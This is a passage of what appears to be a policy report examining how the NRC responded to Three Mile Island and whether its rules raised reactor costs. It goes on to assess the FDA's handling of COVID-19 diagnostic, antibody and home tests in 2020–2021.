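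Three years later, Congress still had no full account of which items the NRC and the companies had finished. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985) recommended that the NRC report on each of the 176 items. The NRC's chairman delivered that account in January 1987, almost eight years after the accident. Until then, people outside the agency would have struggled to tell which lessons plants had put into practice and which the NRC had only promised.

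The NRC's ten-year review is mostly favorable, but the agency was reviewing its own work. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, was much harsher. It argued that the NRC had let significant safety problems go unresolved for years, and that some issues the agency itself had ranked as high priority were still open. Both accounts could be right, because an agency can complete most of a long list and leave the hardest items until last.

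Blandford and May found that, across the nuclear accidents they surveyed, companies more often adopted changes that also made plants run more efficiently, such as better and more standardized procedures. Companies were slower to spend money up front on protection against an uncertain disaster, such as a flood. If this pattern holds generally, a regulator can leave changes that improve efficiency largely to the companies and should use its limited authority to get them to protect against uncertain disasters.

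### The companies' own inspectors

After the accident, the companies that owned reactors created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other companies, to watch people work and compare what they do with the best practice elsewhere, and then rates the plant. It also runs the national system for accrediting operator training, which the NRC monitors.

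The ratings are confidential, but INPO's general findings about operating procedures and their consequences are public. Blandford and May consider this a good balance between openness and privacy. They argue that people will not be frank about what needs fixing unless the early discussion is private. An operator would probably be less willing to tell a visiting engineer that a procedure makes no sense if the remark might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The drawback, as with bank supervisors, is that the public can't check whether INPO rates its members too kindly.

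INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but companies had other reasons to take it seriously. After Three Mile Island, every owner knew that an accident at somebody else's reactor could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so well-run companies had a selfish reason to press badly run ones to improve. At closed meetings, executives learned how their plants compared with those of their peers, and insurers took INPO's ratings into account. A company that ignored INPO also risked attracting the attention of the NRC, which could shut its plant.

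That last point makes it risky to treat INPO as proof that an industry can regulate itself. INPO had a small membership, a shared reputation and a powerful regulator in the background, and it is hard to know how well it would have done without the regulator. Its strength was also in operations. It could teach a crew to respond to a stuck valve, but it was less suited to getting a company to build a costly sea wall.

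### Putting numbers on a chain of failures

The other big change was how engineers decided which dangers to worry about. Regulators had traditionally picked a few severe accidents, such as the break of a large pipe, and required designs to survive them. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers work out what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. They trace the chains of smaller failures that could lead to a melted core and multiply the probabilities along each chain.

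Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relief valve opens five times a year, that it sticks open once in every 100 openings, and that operators misread the problem in one case out of ten. The reactor will then have a serious accident of this kind about once in 200 years, because 5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year. Seventy such plants would average one accident about every three years, even though the rate may sound tolerable for a single plant. If a better indicator light cuts the misreadings to one in 100, the 70 plants would average one accident in nearly 30 years. A cheap light can therefore do more good than a thicker pipe, which isn't obvious without the arithmetic.

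A large federal study used probabilistic risk assessment in 1975 and found that small leaks and human errors mattered more than most engineers had assumed. Its findings looked far more relevant after Three Mile Island. In 1988 the NRC began requiring operators to search their plants systematically for vulnerabilities, and most chose to use probabilistic risk assessment.

Blanco and colleagues found that the average number of safety-related events per month fell by 12 percent after plants adopted it. The drop was 27 percent at plants that had adopted it before the requirement, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study, *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* The researchers suggest that the benefits may take years to appear, or that the early adopters' improvements had already spread to other plants by the time those plants did their own assessments. Another possible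 explanation is that the companies that volunteered were better run and more willing to act on what they found.

Repeated failures of the same equipment fell from 4.5 percent of monthly events to 1.8 percent. This share is close to a direct measure of whether a plant learns from its own mishaps. By the summary's own figures, the drop in repeat failures accounts for roughly a quarter of the overall decline, although the summary says it accounts for most of it. For every 100 events before the assessments, there were 88 afterwards, and repeats fell from 4.5 to about 1.6, or about 3 of the 12 fewer events.

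The assessments also seem to have paid for themselves. The researchers estimate that the assessments reduced production costs by $20.6 million, while carrying one out cost at most $1 million (both in 2001 dollars). This gives some support to the third view, that safety and performance can improve together, although the $1 million may not include the cost of fixing the problems an assessment found.

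### Whether reactors became safer

Researchers measure reactor safety by counting more common events that might lead to an accident, because meltdowns are too rare to be a useful measure. American commercial reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. Even if each reactor had a 1 in 4,500 chance of melting down every year, there would be about a 37 percent chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time.

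David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, chose unplanned outages. Most of these begin with a "scram", an emergency shutdown of the reactor, which puts extreme stress on the equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident. They used a statistical method called a Cox proportional hazards model, which has the general form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the risk that a reactor that has run without interruption for time t will have an unplanned outage in the next moment. The baseline h₀(t) allows this risk to change as the run gets longer. Each x is a fact about the reactor or the period, such as whether the date falls after the accident, and each β gives the effect of that fact. For example, a β of −0.5 for the years after the accident would reduce the risk at every point in a run by 39 percent, since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. This model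 is better than a simple count because it compares reactors at the same stage of a run.

David and colleagues found that the risk of unplanned outages fell substantially after the NRC's efforts to improve safety. Their study is the best evidence here of a change after the accident because it compares the periods before and after. The monthly NRC reports it cites start in 1976, so they cover about three years before the accident.

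NRC figures show a large improvement in plant safety after 1985. The agency's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports more than 500 automatic shutdowns (scrams) in 1985 and about 50 in 2007, when 104 reactors were running. (One line gives "02 shutdowns" for 2007, which must be a misprint, because the fact sheet gives about 50 elsewhere and describes the fall as nearly tenfold.) Significant events, such as a shutdown with complications or a degraded safety system, fell from almost 2.5 per reactor to 0.1. Workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80 percent. These trends cannot show how much the accident changed, because plants had six years to respond to it before the figures begin.

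A plant can also have few scrams while a danger quietly builds up. During the years these figures cover, acid was eating into the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse, and the reactor kept running.

### How much credit the new rules deserve

The NRC's requirements, INPO's inspections and the shock of the accident reached every American plant at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group of American reactors for comparison. When Grabowski and his colleagues studied the 1962 drug law, they could at least compare the United States with Britain. Researchers can't tell from a before-and-after study of American reactors how much of the fall in outages came from rules and how much from plant managers' dread of a poor rating in front of other companies.

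Operators' financial incentives were changing as well. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment, a sudden and lasting increase in the intensity of NRC regulation. But it notes that the state commissions that set electricity prices also became more likely to stop companies from passing operating costs on to customers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2011) describes how about half of the country's reactors later passed from public utilities to independent power producers. Those owners lose income whenever a reactor stops, so they have a reason to prevent scrams whatever the NRC requires. Some policymakers feared that the same motive would tempt owners to neglect safety.

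Operators might also simply have got better with practice. Comparing plants at the same age is one way to check. A reactor that opened in 1986 should have had about as many outages in its first year as one that opened in 1976 if practice explains the improvement, and fewer if the new rules and training explain it.

Separating the effects of the rules from those of peer pressure would take more detailed records. Blanco and colleagues could estimate the effect of risk assessments because plants adopted them at different times. The delays that the GAO complained about might allow a similar estimate for the Action Plan, if researchers knew when each plant finished a requirement and compared its outages before and after. They would also need each plant's INPO ratings, which are confidential.

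## Whether the new rules stopped American reactor building

Applying the lessons of Three Mile Island cost money, and companies had to apply many of them to reactors they were still building. When Scholl told Khanna that the NRC had blocked nuclear power, he was summarizing a common argument that the NRC added so many requirements after the accident that nobody could afford to build a reactor. If that is right, the response to an accident that injured nobody was a wrong refusal on a very large scale, because the country burned coal and gas instead.

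The main evidence comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. For American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and opened later, the median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and the median construction time was 2.2 times as long.

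These are "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would have cost if its builders had finished it in a single night. They include labor, materials, equipment and engineering, but not the interest a company pays during construction. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that leaving out interest hides much of the real cost. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, based mostly at the University of Sussex, make the same objection in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They point out that, by the original 2016 paper's own figures, interest made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of the average American reactor.

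That is a good objection to the paper's broader conclusion that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. But counting interest makes the accident's effect on costs look larger. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 10 percent and spends it evenly over six years. It will owe about $350 million in interest when the plant opens. If the plant instead costs $2.8 billion and takes thirteen years, the interest comes to about $2.7 billion. The overnight cost is 2.8 times as high, but the full cost is about four times as high.

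A bigger problem is that the comparison sorts reactors by when they opened. Suppose that companies began ten reactors in 1972 and that, with no accident, half would have taken six years and half ten. The fast ones open in 1978 and count as "before", while the slow ones open in 1982 and count as "after". The later group took two-thirds longer to build even though the accident changed nothing. Grouping reactors by when construction began would avoid this, and Koomey and Hultman had done so in a 2007 study. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs through new requirements and longer borrowing, but they deny that it was the main reason the industry declined.

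Most of the critics' other objections don't affect the American comparison. They distrust the South Korean figures, for example, because the country's nuclear utility supplied them without an independent audit. They also complain that nobody can check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, offers the data for download with its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

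### Rebuilding a half-built plant

A requirement can cost far more to meet after construction has begun than during design. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) gives the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. An engineer who knows about the pipe beforehand can design the beam to fit it. If the beam is already in place, workers may have to cut and strengthen it, or engineers may have to reroute the pipe and redo anything in its new path. Other crews wait in the meantime, and a nuclear site could employ as many as 5,000 construction workers.

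The same analysis cites an estimate that the changes required after Three Mile Island added 10 percent to a new plant's labor costs and 15 percent to its material costs, far less than the 180 percent rise that Lovering and her colleagues found. So if these changes caused most of that rise, they must have done so through rework and delay at plants that were already partly built.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), gives this explanation some support. It divides the cost of a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 items and measures how much each added to the total increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor design had not changed.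 Crews also installed much less steel and concrete per hour of work in 1980 than in 1979.

The timing of that drop fits the accident, but rework accounted for only part of the time lost on site. A 1980 study of nuclear plant workers, summarized by the Institute for Progress, found that they lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to crowded work areas and coordination with other crews, and just under 6 hours to redoing work. Late rule changes can also cause missing materials and crowding, but so can poor management. The owner of St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor under construction during the accident, still finished it in six years at a competitive cost.

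The Institute for Progress also reads the MIT study as attributing at least 30 percent of the cost increase from 1976 to 1988 to regulation. But the study's figure covers 1976 to 2017 and only the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so it shouldn't be applied to the whole plant. It measures how much inspectors and other safety staff slowed the work on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues think safety rules probably also influenced the other causes they identified, so the figure isn't an upper limit on the effect of regulation.

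### The trouble before 1979

American companies had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports 38 orders in 1972, 37 in 1973 and 33 in 1974, but only 4 in 1975 and 3 in 1976. Companies also canceled 16 earlier orders in 1975 and 1976, so the total on order shrank.

Costs were also already rising fast. Plants that opened in 1972 cost an average of $217 per kilowatt of capacity, and those that opened in 1976 cost $560. General prices had risen by 67 percent since 1968, which explains only part of the increase. Montgomery and Quirk blamed shortages and bottlenecks for most of the growth in costs before 1970. For the years after that, they mainly blamed changes that opponents of nuclear power had won in the licensing process, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards.

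The most important of these changes came from a court. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess the full environmental effects of the reactors it licensed, including those it had already let companies start building. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, reports that major licensing stopped for 17 months, until May 1972. By those dates the halt began months before the ruling, so the ruling can't have caused all of it. The commission's own list of reasons for rising costs in 1973 included licensing delays and new standards, but also late equipment, scarce skilled labor and inflation. The commission added that many of the same trends had made other kinds of power plant more expensive.

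Regulators were also looking harder at safety. Companies that applied for a construction permit in 1966 waited an average of 13 months, while those that applied in 1970 waited almost 38, according to Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy*. Most of the delay came from the regulators' own staff working through real questions about safety and the environment, although Cohen had expected to find opponents dragging out the process with legal maneuvers. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, the year before the accident.

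In 2024, Ted Nordhaus used this history to restate the case against regulation in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. Journalists had argued that regulation couldn't be to blame because costs were rising before Three Mile Island. Nordhaus replied that costs rose in two steps, each after a major change in the rules. Reactors finished after the Calvert Cliffs changes took over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25 percent more. The second, much larger step followed the accident. He accepts that inflation, a lack of standard designs and the utilities' indifference to costs they could pass on to customers also contributed.

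This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks regulation made no difference. But it also makes the accident a less important cause, because the Calvert Cliffs ruling enforced a new environmental law and had nothing to do with a disaster. Regulation as a whole could have done most of the damage even if the rules drawn from Three Mile Island did only some of it.

Regulation doesn't explain the weak demand for electricity, either. Cohen notes that demand stopped following the utilities' forecasts after the 1973 oil embargo. A reactor took ten to twelve years from planning to operation, so a company that ordered one had to guess how much electricity its customers would want by then. If it guessed too high, it would have borrowed heavily for a plant it didn't need.

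### The canceled reactors

By Hultman and Koomey's count, about 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) reply in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the later cancellations were more drastic. Companies abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with 3 before the accident. A company that gives up a partly built reactor loses most of what it has spent, so it must have a strong reason to think finishing would be worse.

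New safety requirements could have stopped American reactor building, but the United States also went through two recessions between 1980 and 1982, and interest rates reached record levels. These causes made each other's effects worse. If new rules stretch a $1 billion project from six years to ten, the delay adds about $130 million in interest when the company borrows at 5 percent, and about $610 million at 15 percent. It makes little sense to divide the $610 million between the rules and the interest rate, because most of it would disappear without the delay or at the lower rate.

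Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that without the accident the United States would have about 200 more reactors today. They used a method called synthetic control, which combines data from other countries to build a comparison that matches the United States before 1979. They attribute the gap that opens between the two afterwards to the accident.

The estimate looks much too high. In July 1976, American companies had 134 reactors at some stage between applying for a construction permit and full commercial operation, and many of those later opened. The country could have had 200 more only if companies had started ordering again in large numbers. The method can also miss the slump in orders, because reactors ordered before the slump were still opening in 1979. The artificial twin could therefore closely match the number of American reactors even though hardly anyone was ordering new ones.

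### What the same lessons cost at finished plants

People in this debate sometimes cite an estimate, of uncertain origin, that only about 12 percent of retrofit costs stemmed from Three Mile Island. The closest match in plants' own accounts is in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis of the Role of Regulation in the Escalation of Capital Additions* (1989). Two companies provided records of their spending on equipment and major repairs at four plants after they opened. The records covered ten years for two of the plants and four years for the others.

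| Plant | Years | Three Mile Island's share of all this spending | Its share of the spending that regulators required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1978–87 | 11% | 32% |
| A2 | 1978–87 | 21% | 33% |
| B1 | 1984–87 | 23% | 59% |
| B2 | 1984–87 | 16% | 40% |

The first plant's figure of 11 percent is low partly because the total includes ordinary repairs, such as the $89 million the owner spent replacing deteriorated steam generators. When the researchers counted only what regulators had required, the accident accounted for about a third of the cost at that plant. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns against drawing firm conclusions about the whole industry from four plants.

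All four plants were already running, so these shares don't show what happened to reactors under construction. But the accounts do show roughly what the requirements cost without the complications of construction. Over ten years, the two plants with full records spent $55 and $72 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars on changes prompted by Three Mile Island, or roughly $100 to $150 in 2010 dollars. If a typical reactor before the accident cost $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, an increase to 2.8 times that would add $1,800 per kilowatt.

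Applying the lessons to a finished plant therefore cost less than a tenth of the increase in costs at unfinished plants. Either rework and delay made the same requirements many times more expensive to meet during construction, or most of the increase had other causes.

### France in the same years

France offers the closest foreign comparison. The French began with a Westinghouse design, adapted it, and kept building through the late 1970s and early 1980s. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that they finished their series of 900-megawatt reactors with "remarkable consistency". American reactors took 40 to 60 months to build in the 1960s, but later ones routinely took 150 to 200.

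France kept building reactors of much the same type after Three Mile Island, but it differed from the United States in more than its safety rules. The French state owned the utility and planned the whole program, so the utility didn't have to persuade private lenders that each reactor would pay for itself.

The French cost figures are also less reliable than the figures for construction time. According to Koomey and colleagues, the national audit that most researchers use left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and other costs. Even Nordhaus, who admires the French program, says that each new class of French reactor cost more than the last. Costs rose more slowly in France than in the United States, but they rose even though the NRC did not regulate French reactors. This suggests that some of the American increase would have happened under a different regulator.

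### The rule on backfitting

The NRC was supposed to have a defense against needless changes to approved plants. Since 1970, a regulation had said that it could require backfitting if the change would give "substantial additional protection". (Pielke writes that the power to order such changes came from rulemaking after Three Mile Island, but it is at least nine years older.)

In practice, regulators ignored their own test. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1985) found that they had formally used the regulation only once, in 1973, for a reactor north of New York City that its owner then chose to close. They made other changes informally. An NRC staff member reviewing an operating license application would ask whether the plant needed some extra piece of equipment. The company could have argued, but it usually installed the equipment because a finished reactor loses money every day it isn't allowed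 to run. The NRC's most senior staff official said the agency had as many as 87 ways of passing new requirements to companies.

Some of these changes did no good. Two companies spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to guard against a danger that the NRC later judged insignificant. A revised testing requirement for emergency diesel generators made them less reliable. In 1981 the NRC concluded that the pace of its new requirements had created "a potential safety problem of unknown dimensions", because companies were putting off major maintenance to keep up.

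In October 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule on backfits. Under the rule, a backfit is any new requirement, including a new interpretation of an old regulation, that the agency imposes after approving construction. To impose one, the NRC has to show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost.

The NRC doesn't have to apply the test when a plant is violating its license or an existing rule, when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the agency is redefining what adequate protection means. A federal appeals court struck down the 1985 version of the rule in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what protection was adequate. The agency reissued the rule in 1988 and made clear that cost could not be a factor in that decision.

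Here is how the test might work, with invented numbers. A new valve would halve the yearly chance of a severe accident at a reactor, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Such an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and the reactor will run for 40 years. Ignoring the usual discount for future benefits, the valve is worth:

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 40 × $10 billion = $20 million

The valve passes the test if workers can fit it for $5 million, but fails if the walls are already up and fitting it would cost $50 million, so the rule most protects companies whose rework would be most expensive. A device that cut the risk by only 1 percent would be worth $400,000, but the NRC could not require it under this test even if it cost $100,000, because the improvement isn't substantial. If the agency decides that adequate protection requires the valve, however, the company must install it even at $50 million.

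The answer also depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident. If that chance were really 1 in 1,000, halving it would be worth $200 million, and the valve would pass at either price. Accidents are one of the main reasons engineers revise such estimates, so some of the changes that followed Three Mile Island would have passed a cost test.

The rule came too late to help most of the reactors caught by the accident. By the end of 1985 companies had finished 86 reactors and were still building 33. GAO thought the new system was sound but that it was too early to judge whether it worked, since the NRC's staff had long disagreed about what counted as a backfit. The rule also did not end late changes. In 2009 the requirement about aircraft hitting reactors forced Westinghouse to alter the containment of a new design, seven years after the company had applied for approval. The Institute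 for Progress says people have blamed this change for delays at two sites in Georgia and South Carolina. In 2025 the president ordered the NRC to set clearer limits on changes during construction, Pielke notes.

A stricter rule on backfitting did not bring reactor orders back, which suggests that fear of backfitting was not the main thing stopping companies from ordering. Companies have canceled plans for more than 30 reactors since 2000 and built only three, according to the MIT Climate Portal's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026). But they may not have trusted the rule, or the requirements already in force may have been enough to put them off.

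### How much the accident explains

The rules adopted after Three Mile Island did not cause the collapse in reactor orders, which happened in 1975, before the accident. They may have helped prevent a recovery, but weak demand and high interest rates would have discouraged buyers for some years anyway. The accident could explain at most the 60 percent of cancellations that came after it. The real share must be smaller, because companies were already canceling reactors and would have canceled some of the later ones without the accident.

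The accident probably mattered most to the reactors under construction at the time. The new equipment and procedures that came from its lessons account for less than a tenth of the increase in those reactors' costs, but the share could be more than half if rework and delay are included. The low estimate is hard to believe because productivity dropped suddenly after 1979, and the high one is doubtful because the comparison sorts slow projects into the later group. Scholl would have a stronger case if he blamed the whole growth of regulation since about 1970, much of which did not come from an accident.

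Researchers could narrow the range by comparing reactors according to how far along construction was in March 1979. If rework was the main cause, costs should have risen most at reactors that were about half built. A reactor still mostly in design could have included the changes cheaply, and one that was nearly finished would have faced costs closer to those at the running plants. If inflation and interest rates were the main cause, costs should have risen most at the reactors with the most work left to do.

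Coal plants the same companies were building at the time would make a useful comparison, because they depended on the same lenders and faced the same weak demand, but the NRC did not regulate them. It would also help to know which changes French regulators required after the accident, and how many of those changes required builders to alter finished work.

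## What the FDA's handling of COVID-19 tests shows

The FDA's decisions about COVID-19 tests are easier to judge than the NRC's effect on reactor building, because the main decisions fell within a few months of 2020 and several outside bodies reviewed them. The agency was first too cautious and then too lax. In February it kept laboratories from using tests the country badly needed. In March it let companies sell antibody tests that nobody had checked, many of which were inaccurate.

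### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

A laboratory-developed test is designed, made and used by a single laboratory, often in a hospital or university. A commercial test is a kit that a company sells to others, which normally requires the FDA's permission. The FDA has said since 1976 that its authority covers laboratory-developed tests too, but for decades it rarely used that authority. This is called enforcement discretion, an agency's announced choice not to act against conduct that its rules forbid. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) says the FDA held back because these tests were traditionally simple and used on few patients. A separate federal program still regulated the laboratories, with inspections every two years for those that do complex testing.

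On February 4, 2020, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department that includes the FDA, declared that circumstances justified the emergency use of unapproved tests for the new coronavirus. Unlike his January 31 declaration of a general public health emergency, this one allowed the FDA to issue emergency use authorizations (EUAs). To get an EUA, a developer has to show that a product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, which takes much less evidence than full approval. For a company that wanted to sell a test kit, an EUA application ran to 100 or 200 pages instead of about 2,000.

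The declaration made it harder for laboratories to introduce tests. The FDA held that any test for the virus now needed an emergency use authorization (EUA), including tests that a laboratory made for its own patients. A hospital that could normally design a test and start using it had to apply first. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* quotes Amesh Adalja, a Johns Hopkins scholar, who said the process "increased regulations on diagnostics while it created an easier pathway for vaccines".

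The declaration did not force the FDA to do this. Gibbs and Javitt, lawyers who represent test makers, argue in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* (2021) that the agency could have kept exercising enforcement discretion. Evans and Clayton, in *Deadly Delay* (2020), question whether the law lets the FDA demand EUAs for a laboratory's own tests. FDA officials told GAO that bad tests can undermine an emergency response, and that the agency had expected laboratories to get EUAs in six earlier emergencies, including the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Gibbs and Javitt say that the FDA left laboratories alone in 2009 and that testing spread quickly as a result. Both accounts could be true if the agency asked for EUAs then but did little about laboratories that went without. By 2020 laboratories had reason to take the demand seriously, because during the Zika outbreak the FDA had sent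 warning letters to laboratories and hospitals over unapproved tests.

### Twenty-five days with one test

Most of these dates come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022).

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 4 | The FDA authorizes a test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a day after receiving the full application |
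| February 6 | The CDC starts shipping kits to public health laboratories |
| February 10 | The CDC tells the FDA that ten laboratories are having trouble with one component |
| February 12 | The number reaches 26 |
| February 21 | The CDC tells the FDA that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
| February 24 | The Association of Public Health Laboratories asks the FDA to let laboratories use their own tests |
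| February 26 | The FDA lets laboratories run the CDC test without the faulty component |
| February 28 | The CDC starts shipping replacement kits |
| February 29 | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it reviews them |

The CDC had made its kit available to 115 laboratories. The component that failed first was meant to detect related viruses in case the new one mutated, and the test worked without it. An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the problem.

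The FDA had assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing for COVID-19 and was surprised to learn from news reports that only seven were. The CDC assured the FDA that those seven and the CDC's own laboratories were meeting the country's needs.

The FDA at first turned down the public health laboratories' request and said that they would need EUAs. On February 28 two professional societies, AACC for clinical chemists and ASM (2020) for microbiologists, wrote to complain about the same requirement. The FDA relaxed it the next day. A laboratory certified for complex work could now start testing once it had checked its test and notified the agency, and then had 15 business days to apply for an EUA. A few days later the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn (2020), told laboratory companies that the agency had "always exercised enforcement discretion" for such tests.

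The FDA denied that its rules had held up testing. It pointed out that only six laboratories (seven by the HHS inspector general's count) used the new freedom in the first week, because many had no test ready or no virus samples to check one against (Brennan, 2020, *What Went Wrong With COVID-19 Testing?*). Samples were indeed scarce: of 226 test developers who told the inspector general's office that they had tried to get them, 173 had found it difficult to some degree.

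But a laboratory that expected to need an EUA had less reason to develop a test in February, so the count for the first week understates what the requirement had prevented. By late March, 65 laboratories had notified the FDA, and by May 11 there were 245, though samples had also become easier to get by then. If the FDA had never asked laboratories for EUAs, the country would probably have gained less than the full 25 days. Even part of that time matters, because an outbreak grows 32-fold in 25 days if infections double every five days.

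The new policy also did not cover samples that people collected at home, and in May the FDA halted a Seattle project that relied on them. The state health department had approved the project, which had run about 8,500 tests and found dozens of previously undiagnosed infections.

### Antibody tests without review

An antibody test checks the blood for signs that someone's body has already fought the virus, but it can't show whether the person is infected now. The FDA (2020) later explained in a letter to laboratory owners that this was why it had thought more flexibility was appropriate for antibody tests.

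On March 16 the agency let companies sell antibody tests to certified laboratories without obtaining or applying for an EUA. A company only had to check its own test, notify the FDA, and state that the agency had not reviewed the test. Fierce Biotech reports that 37 manufacturers notified the FDA within two weeks, and 164 had done so by the end of April. By early May, the FDA had reviewed only 12 of the tests on the market.

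Some of the tests worked badly, and some companies falsified their data, claimed FDA approval they did not have, or sold their tests for diagnosing current infections. The government had also increased demand. According to *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021), the Trump administration saw antibody tests as a way to help reopen the economy and made insurers cover them.

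Even a fairly good antibody test can mislead people when few of them have had the disease. Suppose 10,000 people take a test and 500 of them have had the virus. The test detects 90 percent of past infections, so it correctly identifies 450 people. It also gives a false positive to 5 percent of the 9,500 who were never infected, or 475 people. More than half of those who test positive have never had the virus, and some may take risks because they think they are immune.

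On May 4 the FDA told manufacturers to apply for an EUA within ten business days, although they could keep selling while they waited. It had also arranged for the National Cancer Institute to check the tests in the institute's laboratories. Two FDA officials wrote that the federal government had never before evaluated tests itself to inform the agency's authorizations. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute had checked lacked adequate performance data. By July 2021 it had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from the list of tests it would tolerate. The two officials called the March policy "flawed" and said that, in hindsight, they would have required review from the start.

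The FDA took seven weeks to tighten its antibody test policy, which is quick compared with the years other agencies in this report took to correct themselves. Nobody knows how many bad tests laboratories used or how much harm those tests did.

### An exemption that outlived its reasons

Unreviewed diagnostic tests also had problems. Of the first seven laboratories to use the February policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with how they had designed or checked theirs. The FDA later examined 125 applications from laboratories and found such problems in 82, about two-thirds. Gibbs and Javitt object that a "problem" could be incomplete paperwork. The FDA worked with laboratories to correct the faults and eventually refused several tests, so the share that gave unreliable results was probably much lower.

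The case for tolerating unreviewed tests weakened as the FDA authorized more tests. Officials told GAO that by the fall of 2020, with nearly 300 tests authorized, they thought the policy's risks had begun to outweigh its benefits. But the FDA did not start to phase out the policy until November 15, 2021. At the end of September 2021, it had authorized 412 tests and was still tolerating 370 that it had not reviewed, without knowing how many of those were in use.

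An exemption, like a restriction, can stay in place after the reasons for it are gone. The FDA had never said what would end the exemption, and it had no deadline for deciding. GAO recommended that the agency write a policy for future emergencies, stating the conditions for beginning and ending enforcement discretion.

### Home tests in the United States and Germany

Rapid tests that people could use at home were a separate problem. They were commercial products, so they had always needed the FDA's permission, and the exemptions of 2020 did not cover them. Rinehart compares the United States with Germany:

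| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Official standard in force | July 2020 | March 2021 |
| Tests approved by the end of April 2021 | 6 | 27 |
| Tests approved by January 2022 | 16 | 38 |
| Price per test in January 2022 | $16.66 | $3.90 |

Germany had begun with looser rules. In late 2020 importers could bring in Chinese tests by forwarding the manufacturer's standard forms to the authorities, and there were soon reports that some tests were not accurate enough. In March 2021 the government raised its standards and set up formal approval. Companies could keep selling their older tests until the existing permissions ran out, but only tests approved under the new standards would count for entry to shops and restaurants or qualify for payment under a new public testing program. Germany had let in poor tests, as the FDA did with antibody tests, but when it tightened the rules it also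 gave companies a strong reason to seek approval and then decided quickly.

The FDA required a home test to detect at least 90 percent of infections and give no more than 1 percent false positives, and the company had to study whether 100 ordinary people could use it. Germany allowed Roche's test in February 2021, but Roche learned that summer that its European trials would not be enough for the FDA. A former FDA reviewer told ProPublica that he could assess an application within days, but that it then sat with his superiors, who neither rejected the bad tests nor approved the good ones.

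Some of the delay came from too many applications rather than indecision. One company, Nanōmix, applied in February 2021, waited until June for the FDA's questions, and lost its place in line because it could not answer within 48 hours. The HHS Office of Inspector General says the FDA had adopted such deadlines to cope with the volume. The FDA's average review time rose from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days by December 2021.

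The number of approved tests is also only a rough guide to supply, since one large manufacturer can make more kits than ten small ones. Rinehart cites an estimate that giving Americans rapid tests from June to December 2020 could have prevented 117,000 deaths, and he attributes these deaths to the FDA's delay. That goes too far, because preventing them would also have required factories to make the tests and people to use them often and stay home when they tested positive.

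### Why the tests were late

One explanation, which Rinehart supports with the familiar argument about blame, is that old drug disasters had left the FDA too cautious. He also shows that the agency has long distrusted home tests. It recalled a home pregnancy test in 1972 and took seven years, until 2012, to approve a rapid HIV test for home use. But those decisions came from doubts about whether ordinary people could use a test correctly, and had little to do with disasters such as thalidomide.

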